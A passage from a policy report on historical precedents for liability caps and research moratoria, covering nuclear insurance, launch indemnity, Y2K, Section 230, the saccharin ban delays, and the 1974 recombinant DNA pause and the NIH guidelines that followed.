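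In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which proposes a similar system for developers of frontier AI, Trout (2024) instead replies that liability is always limited in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If lawmakers set the cap well above that amount and make insurance compulsory, Trout argues, victims will be better protected and the company will pay for its risk through premiums every year, before any accident.

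That reply is only partly convincing for nuclear power. Victims do gain, because the total fund is larger than many owners could provide alone. But several of the utilities that own US reactors are worth tens of billions of dollars, and each would have to contribute only $165.9 million per reactor. Without the cap, they could lose much more.

Trout argues more persuasively that the system gives other people a reason to watch each owner. Insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants. Owners also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections and shares good practice. They must belong to the institute to join the industry's mutual insurer. In one case, a utility did not heed the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's senior executives lost their jobs. Shared liability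 strengthens this pressure, since every owner would pay for an accident at another owner's plant.

A taxpayer-funded backstop creates less of that pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, contrasts Price-Anderson with the federal programme that supports terrorism insurance. It calls the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has produced moral hazard. By that standard, the 1975 change improved the nuclear system's incentives as well as saving public money. Some moral hazard remains, because under the Act the industry still pays nothing for damage above $16.3 billion.

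### Government cover for rocket launches

In 1988 Congress created a similar system for commercial rocket launches, partly to help US companies compete with government-supported foreign rivals. A launch company must carry insurance against claims by the public up to the largest loss the FAA considers reasonably probable, capped at $500 million. The government may then pay the next $1.5 billion, a sum that rises with inflation. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

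The launch system therefore protects companies against a middle band of losses, whereas Price-Anderson protects them against the most extreme ones. The government's promise is also weaker than the original nuclear indemnity, because Congress would have to approve the money after an accident. Launch companies do not pay for one another's accidents, so they have less financial reason to watch their competitors.

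Congress has repeatedly extended the launch liability system. In 2004 it added passengers and their waivers of claims to the system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the arrangements for passengers expire on September 30, 2028. That is nine months after the learning period is due to end, so Congress will face decisions about passengers' safety and their legal rights in the same year.

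### The Y2K Act and its fixed end

In the late 1990s many computer systems stored only the last two digits of the year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Software companies and their customers feared a wave of lawsuits. The Y2K Act of July 1999 gave businesses time to fix a fault before a customer could sue. It also limited punitive damages against small firms and generally made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm. The Act did not apply to personal injury claims.

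The Act covered only failures that occurred before January 1, 2003, and Congress did not extend it. The danger had a known date, so by early 2000 everyone could see how many systems had failed. Companies also no longer needed protection once they had repaired their software. A nuclear accident could happen in any year, so decades without a catastrophe, though reassuring, cannot show that the next decade will be safe, and a new reactor needs cover for its whole working life.

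### Section 230, a protection without an expiry date

Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, also protected a young industry from lawsuits. It prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post, and protects platforms that remove material in good faith. The platform isn't liable for the claims Section 230 covers, though the person who wrote the post may be. The law sets no ceiling on damages and creates no fund for people who are harmed.

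Section 230 has no expiry date, so platforms keep its liability protection unless Congress changes the law. Congress has done so, most notably in 2018, when it removed protection against some claims connected with sex trafficking.

Some legislators have tried to reverse that default. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Congress would have that time to write a replacement, and the platforms' supporters would have to find the votes for one before the protection ended.

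## Saccharin: a blocked ban with studies ordered by law

Saccharin was 98 years old when Congress temporarily blocked a ban on it in 1977, so it was not an emerging technology. This report includes it because Congress also ordered research, and research eventually settled whether the ban was needed.

Two chemists at Johns Hopkins University discovered saccharin in 1879. Officials were arguing about its safety by 1907, according to Cummings's 1984 doctoral thesis, *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners*. The government's chief food chemist wanted to ban it, but President Theodore Roosevelt, who used it every day, called its critics idiots. Diet drinks later gave saccharin a mass market. In 1969 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned its main rival, cyclamate, because of animal tests, leaving saccharin as the only artificial sweetener on sale in the United States. By 1978 an estimated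 50 to 70 million Americans used it regularly.

### Tumours in rats and the Delaney clause

The case against saccharin rested on two-generation experiments, in which researchers fed it to female rats and then to their offspring for life. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported that all three such experiments had found cancer. Other experiments had not, but the office judged none of them comparable in design. Canadian government scientists had tested an impurity left over from manufacturing and found that it did not cause the bladder tumours.

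US law left little room to weigh this evidence. Under the Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, no additive is considered safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose or any benefits. Two FDA scientists, Cordle and Miller, wrote in *Using Epidemiology to Regulate Food Additives* that the clause allowed the agency no discretion. Yet the FDA had invoked it only twice before, both times against packaging materials. The agency maintained that the general safety rules for additives would have required it to ban saccharin anyway.

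In April 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin in food, drinks and any cosmetics that people might swallow. Shops could still have sold it as a non-prescription drug for sweetening food at the table if manufacturers proved that it helped diabetics or dieters.

Much of the public argument was about dose. The rats had eaten a diet containing 5% to 7.5% saccharin, according to the NIH, the government's medical research agency. *Safety and efficacy of sodium saccharin when used as a feed flavour* reports that toxicologists later equated 1% of a rat's diet with 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. To match the 5% dose, a 70-kilogram person would have to consume 175 grams of saccharin a day. Federal rules allow at most 144 milligrams in a 12-ounce can, so reaching that dose would take about 1,200 cans a day.

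The FDA's acting commissioner cited a figure of 800 cans to reassure people, but newspapers and the diet industry used it to ridicule the ban. The Calorie Control Council, an industry group, spent close to $1 million on its campaign in less than a month. In one survey, 69% of people thought the dangers had been exaggerated.

Toxicologists use high doses because they can test only a limited number of animals. If a normal dose gave one rat in 1,000 a tumour, a group of 100 rats would have about a 90% chance of showing none. But a very high dose may cause harm in a way that a low dose never would, and in 1977 nobody knew whether this was true of saccharin.

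### An 18-month bar and two reports

Congress responded with the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which passed the Senate 87 to 7 and the House 375 to 23. The president signed it on November 23, 1977. For 18 months, the FDA could not restrict saccharin solely because of studies it already had. New evidence could still justify a ban, just as an accident can justify a passenger-safety rule during the spaceflight pause. Later experiments also produced tumours in rats, but the FDA never used the exception for new evidence.

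From February 1978, every food containing saccharin had to carry a label warning that it "may be hazardous to your health" and that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Shops had to display a similar notice.

The Act also ordered two studies and told the government to offer them to the National Academy of Sciences first. One, due within 12 months, was to examine the impurities in saccharin, their toxicity, and any health benefits of artificial sweeteners. The other, due within 15 months, was to review how well scientists could predict human cancer from animal tests and how food law should balance risks and benefits. Both were due before the bar was set to expire, whereas Congress received the FAA's second spaceflight plan only two days before the spaceflight pause was due to end.

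Neither order required new animal experiments or new interviews with cancer patients. The Act directed the reviewers of food policy to work from "available information".

In 1978 the Academy called saccharin a low-potency carcinogen, but warned that even a small risk could matter when so many people were exposed. It could not tell from the rat studies how strong the effect would be in humans. In 1979 an Academy committee recommended a single safety standard that would class risks as low, moderate or high and allow regulators to consider benefits. Congress did not adopt it, and none of the 62 bills introduced in 1977 to amend or repeal the Delaney clause passed.

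### Thirteen months without a bar

When the bar expired on May 23, 1979, the FDA could again finish its ban, but saccharin did not become illegal that day. *Focus on...food safety* (1979) reports that Commissioner Donald Kennedy said the law still required a ban. He said the agency did not plan to rush and could not take final action for at least 12 to 15 months after the bar ended. The FDA's own procedures therefore delayed any final ban until at least May 1980.

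The House passed an extension in July 1979, but the Senate did not pass it until June 1980. The president signed *Public Law 96-273* (1980) eight days later, at about the earliest date the FDA could have completed a ban. Congress then passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act Amendment of 1981* (1981), the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act Amendment of 1983* (1983) and *Public Law 99-46* (1985).

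| Signed | Time since the bar had expired | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| November 23, 1977 | Original Act | May 23, 1979 |
| June 17, 1980 | Nearly 13 months | June 30, 1981 |
| August 14, 1981 | About six weeks | August 14, 1983 |
| April 22, 1983 | None (nearly four months early) | April 22, 1985 |
| May 24, 1985 | About a month | May 1, 1987 |

Each of these extensions was a separate act that changed only the date the period ended. Congress kept extending the bar after 1987, and *Sweets for the Sweet* (1997) describes it as still in effect.

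Before legislators voted in 1985, FDA Commissioner Frank Young told a Senate committee that eight years of research had revealed no significant new dangers and that he would not oppose extending the moratorium another three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). The committee cut the extension to two years, the Pink Sheet's *Saccharin bill passes Senate cmte* reported.

Reassuring studies in people could not remove the need to block the ban, because the Delaney clause applied to any additive that caused cancer in animals. As long as saccharin caused tumours in rats, Congress had to keep renewing the block or change the clause.

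### Bladder cancer in people

Most of the human research consisted of case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In 1977 a working group led by FDA scientists examined three such studies. Two, with 418 and 163 bladder cancer patients, found no link to artificial sweeteners. The third, with 632 Canadian patients, found that users had 1.6 times the risk of non-users. Cordle and Miller report that each study had flaws serious enough to reverse its result. In the Canadian study, for example, someone could have counted as a "user" after a single tablet or diet drink in a lifetime. The group recommended further research.

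The National Cancer Institute began a much larger study in 1978. Its researchers interviewed 3,010 patients and 5,783 other people in five states and five metropolitan areas. The relative risk for people who had ever used artificial sweeteners was 1.01, practically the same as for those who never had. The results suggested that any increase was no more than 11%.

That limit was still too high to rule out substantial harm. If 2 in every 100 people would get bladder cancer in their lifetimes without using saccharin, an 11% increase would mean 110,000 extra cases among 50 million users.

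The study also found small increases in risk among some groups, including heavy users of sweeteners. Hoover and Strasser (1980), in *Artificial sweeteners and human bladder cancer*, reported that the risk did not rise steadily with the dose, as a causal effect usually would. They concluded that these links suggested sweeteners were weakly carcinogenic but did not establish a cause.

Other studies made a real effect look less likely. Researchers in Boston found a relative risk of 0.9 overall, higher among women and lower among men, whereas the earlier Canadian study had suggested a danger to men. In Manchester and in Nagoya, Japan, where many people had used saccharin during and after the Second World War, the risk did not rise consistently with longer or more frequent use.

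Danish researchers studied exposure before birth and in early childhood, the closest human equivalent of the two-generation rat experiments. They found no increase in bladder cancer among people born during the war, when saccharin use was high. But those people were only 30 to 35 years old, and bladder cancer mostly affects older people.

By 1985, case-control studies had covered more than 5,000 patients. *A review of epidemiological studies on artificial sweeteners and bladder cancer* (1985) combined them and calculated a relative risk below 0.98. Among 27,000 diabetics, who tend to use more sweetener, deaths from bladder cancer were 30% lower than expected. The review concluded that saccharin was not related to bladder cancer in humans.

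### Why the rats got tumours

Explaining the animal results took longer. In July 1980 *Ortho-toluene sulphonamide and saccharin in the promotion of bladder cancer* confirmed that the manufacturing impurity was not the cause, but noted that the mechanism was still unknown. An international expert committee on food additives had temporarily halved its recommended daily limit to 2.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. According to *Re‐evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)*, the committee kept the lower limit in 1984 while it awaited evidence on the mechanism, and later restored the limit of 5 milligrams.

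A larger two-generation experiment fed rats six diets containing between 1% and 7.5% sodium saccharin, the common commercial form. Only males developed bladder tumours. At 3% and above, the sweetener also disrupted the animals' digestion and slowed their growth.

Scientists eventually proposed an explanation based on the chemistry of rat urine. At high doses, saccharin binds to proteins in the urine, and a calcium phosphate deposit containing crystals forms. The crystals scrape the bladder lining. Cells then multiply to repair the damage, and repeated division gives cancer more chances to develop.

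*Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners* describes several findings that fit this account. Neither calcium saccharin nor the acid form causes tumours, so the saccharin molecule alone is not enough to cause them. Rats fed sodium saccharin developed tumours only if they started eating it within about 30 days of birth, and only in the bladder.

According to California's environmental health agency, OEHHA, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that this mechanism does not apply to people because the composition of their urine is critically different. The international agency moved saccharin from "possibly carcinogenic to humans" to a category for substances it cannot classify.

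### The slow removal of the warnings

The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, 14 years after announcing it. The agency was clearing out old proposals it had never finished, and withdrew 89 of them in a single notice that December (FDA, 2003).

Meanwhile, the federal government had added saccharin to its list of suspected carcinogens in 1981. The Calorie Control Council asked for a review in 1997, according to the National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens* (2009). The programme's advisers voted 4 to 3 to keep the listing, according to Oncology News International's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an ‘Anticipated’ Carcinogen*. The government nevertheless removed saccharin in May 2000 because the rat results did not apply to humans, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*.

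The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected in *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that nobody had done a better human study than the one published in 1980. It also cited tumours in other organs of laboratory animals, which the international agency did not accept as evidence against saccharin. The objection about the human data had some merit, because those data were already reassuring by 1985 and scientists changed their judgement afterwards mainly because of the explanation of the rat tumours.

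Congress ended the requirement for shop notices with *Public Law 104-124* (1996) and the requirement for product labels in December 2000. The 1977 Act had allowed the government to remove either warning by regulation if scientific knowledge changed, but Congress removed both by statute.

### What the Act and the label achieved

The Act did not order the studies that settled the question. The National Cancer Institute's study followed a recommendation from government scientists, and the research in Britain, Japan and Denmark did not depend on US sales of saccharin. A ban would not have prevented case-control studies either, because researchers asked people about their past use of sweeteners.

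The history of cyclamate suggests that the Act was useful because it kept saccharin on sale while scientists resolved the doubts about it. By 1984, Cummings writes, further research had virtually cleared cyclamate of causing cancer, but it was still banned despite its manufacturer's legal efforts. If the human studies of saccharin had found a real danger, however, consumers would have been exposed to it while the ban was blocked.

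The label's effect is harder to judge. The Independent's *Saccharin taken off list of agents causing cancer* says the label reduced sales and helped rival sweeteners. But Agriculture Department figures in Cummings's thesis show that use per person rose by 9% between 1977 and 1983. Growth slowed from nearly 7% a year in the four years before the Act to about 1.5% a year afterwards. Both the label and the publicity about cancer may have contributed to the slowdown. A later fall in saccharin sales could be due to aspartame, a new competitor that reached the market in 1981 and that the FDA allowed in soft drinks in 1983.

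Cummings concluded that warning labels on saccharin products and cigarettes had not hurt sales, and that most consumers never read them. The tobacco company Philip Morris funded the research, though Cummings reported no attempt to influence it. The saccharin label was still politically useful, because most people surveyed after the FDA's announcement preferred a warning to a ban.

The FDA tried to revoke its permission for saccharin in 1977, but as of July 2026 the sweetener is still allowed only on an interim basis, according to eCFR's *Food Additives Permitted in Food or in Contact with Food* (1977), part of the online federal rulebook. That permission will end when the agency rules on saccharin's safety. Officially, the agency is still waiting for the results of Canadian studies that were under way in 1977.

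## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 research pause and the rules that followed

Unlike Congress, which kept saccharin on sale while scientists studied its safety, molecular biologists in 1974 voluntarily stopped some of their own experiments until they could judge the danger. The pause lasted seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, then replaced the pause with guidelines and did not propose replacing them until 2026.

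### Joining genes from different organisms

To combine DNA from different organisms, researchers typically use a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their main chromosome. They cut the loop open with an enzyme, insert DNA from a frog, a fly or a person, and put the loop back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, both new cells receive a copy of the added DNA. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, notes that the foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less in a cell with thousands. The technique let scientists copy a gene for study, and perhaps make bacteria produce human proteins such as insulin.

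Scientists worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread. Most experiments used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, telephoned Berg to object and later compared the situation to the time before Hiroshima. Mertz dropped the experiment.

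Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that joining DNA and copying it in bacteria was fairly simple. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they copied frog DNA this way. Scientists who heard Boyer describe the early results at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and Berg chaired the Academy's committee.

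### The voluntary pause of July 1974

On July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it.

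The 1974 letter calling for the pause acknowledged that the concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research. It set no expiry date. Scientists were to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. But the letter also called for an NIH committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a likely end.

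Many scientists protested, but they universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Although nobody inspected laboratories, several circumstances made compliance likely. The field was small, and Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the method and supplied some of the key materials, signed the letter. The request covered only some experiments, and scientists could expect a decision within months.

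The researchers also had a reason to limit their own work before someone else did. Berg later recalled, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the research pause that both men were asking colleagues to observe. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) identifies Morrow as one of two of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors who refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks.

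### Asilomar and graded containment

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

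| Risk | Main precautions | Examples of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that releases droplets | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward, weakened bacteria | Most DNA from animal viruses and warm-blooded animals |
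| High | Air locks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment |

The conference's main new idea was to use weakened bacteria. Cabinets and air locks can fail, and people make mistakes, so scientists proposed using organisms that would struggle to survive if they escaped. Researchers could, for example, make a strain dependent on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory.

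The participants continued to defer some experiments: work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, work with toxin genes, and work in more than 10 litres of culture if the product might be harmful.

The Berg letter had said the pause could end once scientists either understood the hazards better or had a way to contain the organisms. Asilomar relied mainly on containment. Scientists still knew little about the hazards, and Berg and colleagues wrote that nobody could say whether the added DNA would help or hinder bacteria in the wild. Containment also depended partly on special strains that researchers were still developing. The participants therefore called their risk ratings interim and expected to revise them in either direction.

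### The NIH guidelines

The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after Asilomar. It did not agree on a draft until December, and NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, then put the draft to a public meeting. On June 23, 1976, NIH (1976) released the final guidelines and immediately applied them to its own laboratories and to all recombinant DNA research it funded. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

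The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. P1 meant an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, and EK2 and EK3 required weakened strains that NIH had approved. NIH also banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

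These rules were tied to research funding, which gave them a force that the Berg letter had lacked, but researchers did not always comply. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid before NIH had certified it, apparently by mistake. Yi reports that the researcher's laboratory continued studying the resulting bacteria for a time after discovering the breach, then destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer who spent time in a neighbouring laboratory wrote that it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

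The guidelines also changed how companies worked. Copying the human insulin gene from natural DNA would have required a P4 laboratory. Genentech, a new company Boyer had co-founded, had chemists build an artificial gene instead. The artificial gene avoided the main concern behind the strict rules, that natural animal DNA might contain hidden viruses. Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, ahead of its academic rivals.

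### A second pause in Cambridge

In June 1976 a local newspaper reported that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who often quarrelled with the university, called public hearings and asked whether such experiments would be safer in an isolated place. He also asked what went down the laboratories' drains, whereas the Asilomar participants had concentrated on what happened inside laboratories. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that the city's main contribution was to treat recombinant DNA as a matter of local public health.

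On July 7 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, but according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by an activist group that took part in the debate, it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. Talbot agrees with the narrower account.

The council extended the moratorium twice. In September it voted unanimously for three more months, partly to wait for a federal statement on the environmental effects of the research. The chairman of the city's review group told Strike that university scientists had agreed to the delay (*Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*). Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci asked for another 90 days in January 1977 and got 30. The pause thus lasted seven months, about as long as the one that followed the Berg letter. It had little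 effect on Harvard because its laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had P3 laboratories.

The council used the time to get advice from a board of residents, including a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a former mayor. City manager James Sullivan explained in a City of Cambridge (1976) letter that he had rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were already divided over the hazards and he doubted he could find experts without fixed views. He also rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because he thought they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

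The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. None of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA, according to Talbot, yet leading scientists on both sides praised their work. The board recommended allowing P3 research with extra precautions. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, objected only that using weakened bacteria in P3 laboratories, as the board required, would have been safe enough for P4 experiments.

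On February 7, 1977, the council adopted the recommendations by 9 votes to 0. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted in favour only after his proposal for a complete ban had failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies. It set fines of $200 a day and allowed the health commissioner to close a laboratory. It also barred experiments that needed more than P3 containment with weakened bacteria, and created a city committee to oversee the rest.

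If NIH later relaxed its requirements for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the change. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to his university that Cambridge forbade work NIH allowed.

### How scientists tested the risk

The Cambridge board reviewed only existing evidence, so biologists still had to find out whether ordinary laboratory bacteria could become dangerous by accident.

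In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease and bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider *E. coli* K-12, a strain first grown from a patient in the 1920s and since used by researchers around the world. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a microbe that causes disease. This removed one of the main fears about the most common experiments. The risks of other organisms remained unsettled, so NIH held separate meetings on viruses and plant diseases.

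The best-known experiment, published in 1979, tested something close to a worst case. NIH scientists led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into laboratory *E. coli*. Mice that ate the live bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Critics pointed to related tests in which some injected preparations did infect mice, though far less readily than the virus itself. Still, the result suggested that moving a virus's genes into bacteria usually made the genes less dangerous, which was reassuring about an accidental escape.

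Biologists also discovered that animal and plant genes contain stretches that cells must edit out before making a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this. Yi reports that NIH took the discovery into account when it relaxed its rules, since it meant that a bacterium could rarely use a natural animal gene.

### Relaxing the guidelines

NIH first revised the guidelines in December 1978, lowering the containment required for most experiments and exempting those it considered least hazardous. It had sent the proposal to more than 2,500 people, held a public hearing, and published a detailed explanation of which suggestions it had accepted or refused.

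The revision also set out a process for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish the proposal for comment, the RAC would discuss it at an open meeting, and an official would publish the decision. NIH used this process to amend the guidelines about every three months, so it could update the rules as the evidence changed without a large political battle each time.

NIH first relaxed its rules significantly in 1978, before it had a formal plan for assessing the risks. It proposed a plan in April 1979 and completed it that September. The 1978 revision therefore relied heavily on expert judgement, including the Falmouth consensus, and results from the formal programme could only support later changes.

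Commercial and political pressure also contributed to the relaxation of the rules, which Yi links to a growing movement for deregulation and private ownership of genetic research. The scientific case for relaxing them could be sound despite this pressure. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant organisms over ten years without any demonstrated harm. The Congressional Research Service (1982) found that many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

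Ten years of safe experience is strong evidence about the routine experiments that made up most of the field, but weaker evidence about those that NIH had banned or confined to its most secure laboratories, because few people had done them. It also cannot show how much of the safety record was due to containment.

### Failed bills and the Coordinated Framework

Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to find a way to apply them to everyone. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which recommended a new law the following year.

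Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and heard from more than 100 witnesses. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Legislators disagreed on many provisions, and scientists lobbied hard. Cohen and others opposed legislation. Harvard, after its troubles with the Cambridge council, wanted any law to put standards under federal control, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The Falmouth findings and the relaxed guidelines then made a new law seem less urgent.

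NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to its recombinant DNA guidelines in January 1980. Companies could register experiments and ask NIH to review their work while keeping trade secrets confidential. The Congressional Research Service reported in 1982 that most companies had decided to follow the guidelines, but federal law provided no way to penalise those that had not.

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell genetically engineered products and test them outdoors. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, a policy statement that divided oversight among three agencies under existing laws. The FDA covered food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture covered plants, plant pests and animal vaccines, and the Environmental Protection Agency covered pesticides and many industrial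 microbes.

The framework rested on the view that a product's risks depend on what it is and how people use it, rather than on whether its makers used genetic engineering. Agencies could therefore apply existing laws, which let them start quickly, with experienced staff and without waiting for Congress. But those laws had their own definitions, and a new organism that fit none of them could escape review. European governments instead wrote separate laws for genetically modified organisms.

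The framework dealt mainly with products and outdoor tests. Scheffler notes that Congress never imposed federal rules on private laboratory research with recombinant DNA.

### The committees that remained

The most durable result of the pause is the local biosafety committee. Since 1976, any institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research has needed one to review experiments. The 1978 revision required each committee to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. That rule still applies, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and most of the committees now also oversee other dangerous biological work, such as research on deadly microbes.

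The national committee's future was less certain. The RAC began with 14 members, all scientists, and by the end of 1978 had 25, including at least six experts in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. By 1982 it was running out of laboratory questions, so it turned to experiments that transfer genes into people. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how the RAC agreed in 1983 to help NIH respond to a report on human genetic engineering, which led to its role in reviewing these trials.

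In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the RAC and leave approval of gene-transfer experiments to the FDA, which already had legal authority over them. That November NIH instead proposed to keep the committee with 15 members (NIH 1996). The RAC survived until 2019, when NIH turned it into an advisory body on new biotechnologies in general.

### Why companies came to want local rules

Federal rules did not bind private firms, so towns and cities could write their own. Scheffler counts ninety sets of local regulations in the Boston area by 2024, many modelled on Cambridge's. Most followed the arrival of companies, long after scientists had stopped worrying about ordinary experiments.

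Biogen, an early biotechnology company, considered several sites before choosing Cambridge in 1980. It wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and its executives thought the political battle in Cambridge was over, whereas neighbouring towns might still impose rules of any kind. While preparing its application, Biogen found that the city had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance a year after passing it. The company helped write the replacement. It accepted inspections and fees, but resisted a full annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building.

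Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and the city refused a permit and considered banning the research. The company eventually moved to Cambridge too. Its chief executive recalled that Vellucci privately promised to "roast" him at the public hearing but said he wanted the company in Cambridge for its jobs and taxes.

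Banks also came to value the rules. A laboratory costs far more than an office and is hard to convert to another use, so lenders wanted proof that local opposition would not close it. They asked the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a company had gone through the city's approval process. From the early 1990s, the industry's association promoted a model ordinance based on the one in Cambridge.

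The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, so strict local rules did not prevent growth. It is harder to show that the rules caused the growth, because the area also had Harvard, MIT and major hospitals, and Genentech prospered in California after choosing a town partly to avoid regulation.

### What scientists left off the agenda

The main criticism of Asilomar is that its organisers reduced a large public question to one of laboratory safety. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but did not. Science for the People wrote to the participants that the public needed to be involved in such decisions.

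Baltimore argued that the excluded subjects involved ethical and political values that could obscure the technical discussion. There was a practical case for excluding them, since the participants had less than four days to decide whether to resume specific experiments, and biologists had no special authority on eugenics or war. The narrower agenda helped them reach an agreement that NIH could turn into rules within 16 months.

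It also left ownership and profit unexamined. These questions were more urgent than human genetic engineering, which was still a distant prospect, because Stanford's patent application was already pending. Yi argues that the pause failed to deal with these commercial motives, which soon influenced the research more than concern about safety did. The organisers could reasonably have limited the conference to laboratory hazards if they had referred the other questions elsewhere, but the Berg letter proposed no forum for them.

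A separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, covered military use. It took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) consider the two events together and note that scientists organised Asilomar and governments organised the convention.

Other historians used the anniversary to look beyond the scientists who met in California. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European committees discussed the same hazards and left each country to choose between the American and British guidelines. Scheffler's work on Boston shows that the question of public involvement, which the organisers had tried to avoid, came up again whenever a company wanted to build near people's homes.

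### NIH's plan to replace its guidelines

In September 2025, NIH (2025) began overhauling its biosafety rules, saying they needed to keep pace with newer risks. The agency published a draft policy on August 19, 2026 and took comments until October 19. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the final version will replace the recombinant DNA guidelines. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled it for fall 2026.

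The draft covers all biological hazards, whether or not a researcher has altered an organism's DNA. It would reduce paperwork for low-risk research and give local biosafety committees a stronger role, according to NIH's *Request for Comment*. NIH would thus keep the committees but drop the 1974 premise that recombinant DNA needs special rules because of the technique itself.

If NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version remains in force in Cambridge under the city's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022).

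## Growth hormone for dairy cows and GM crops in Europe

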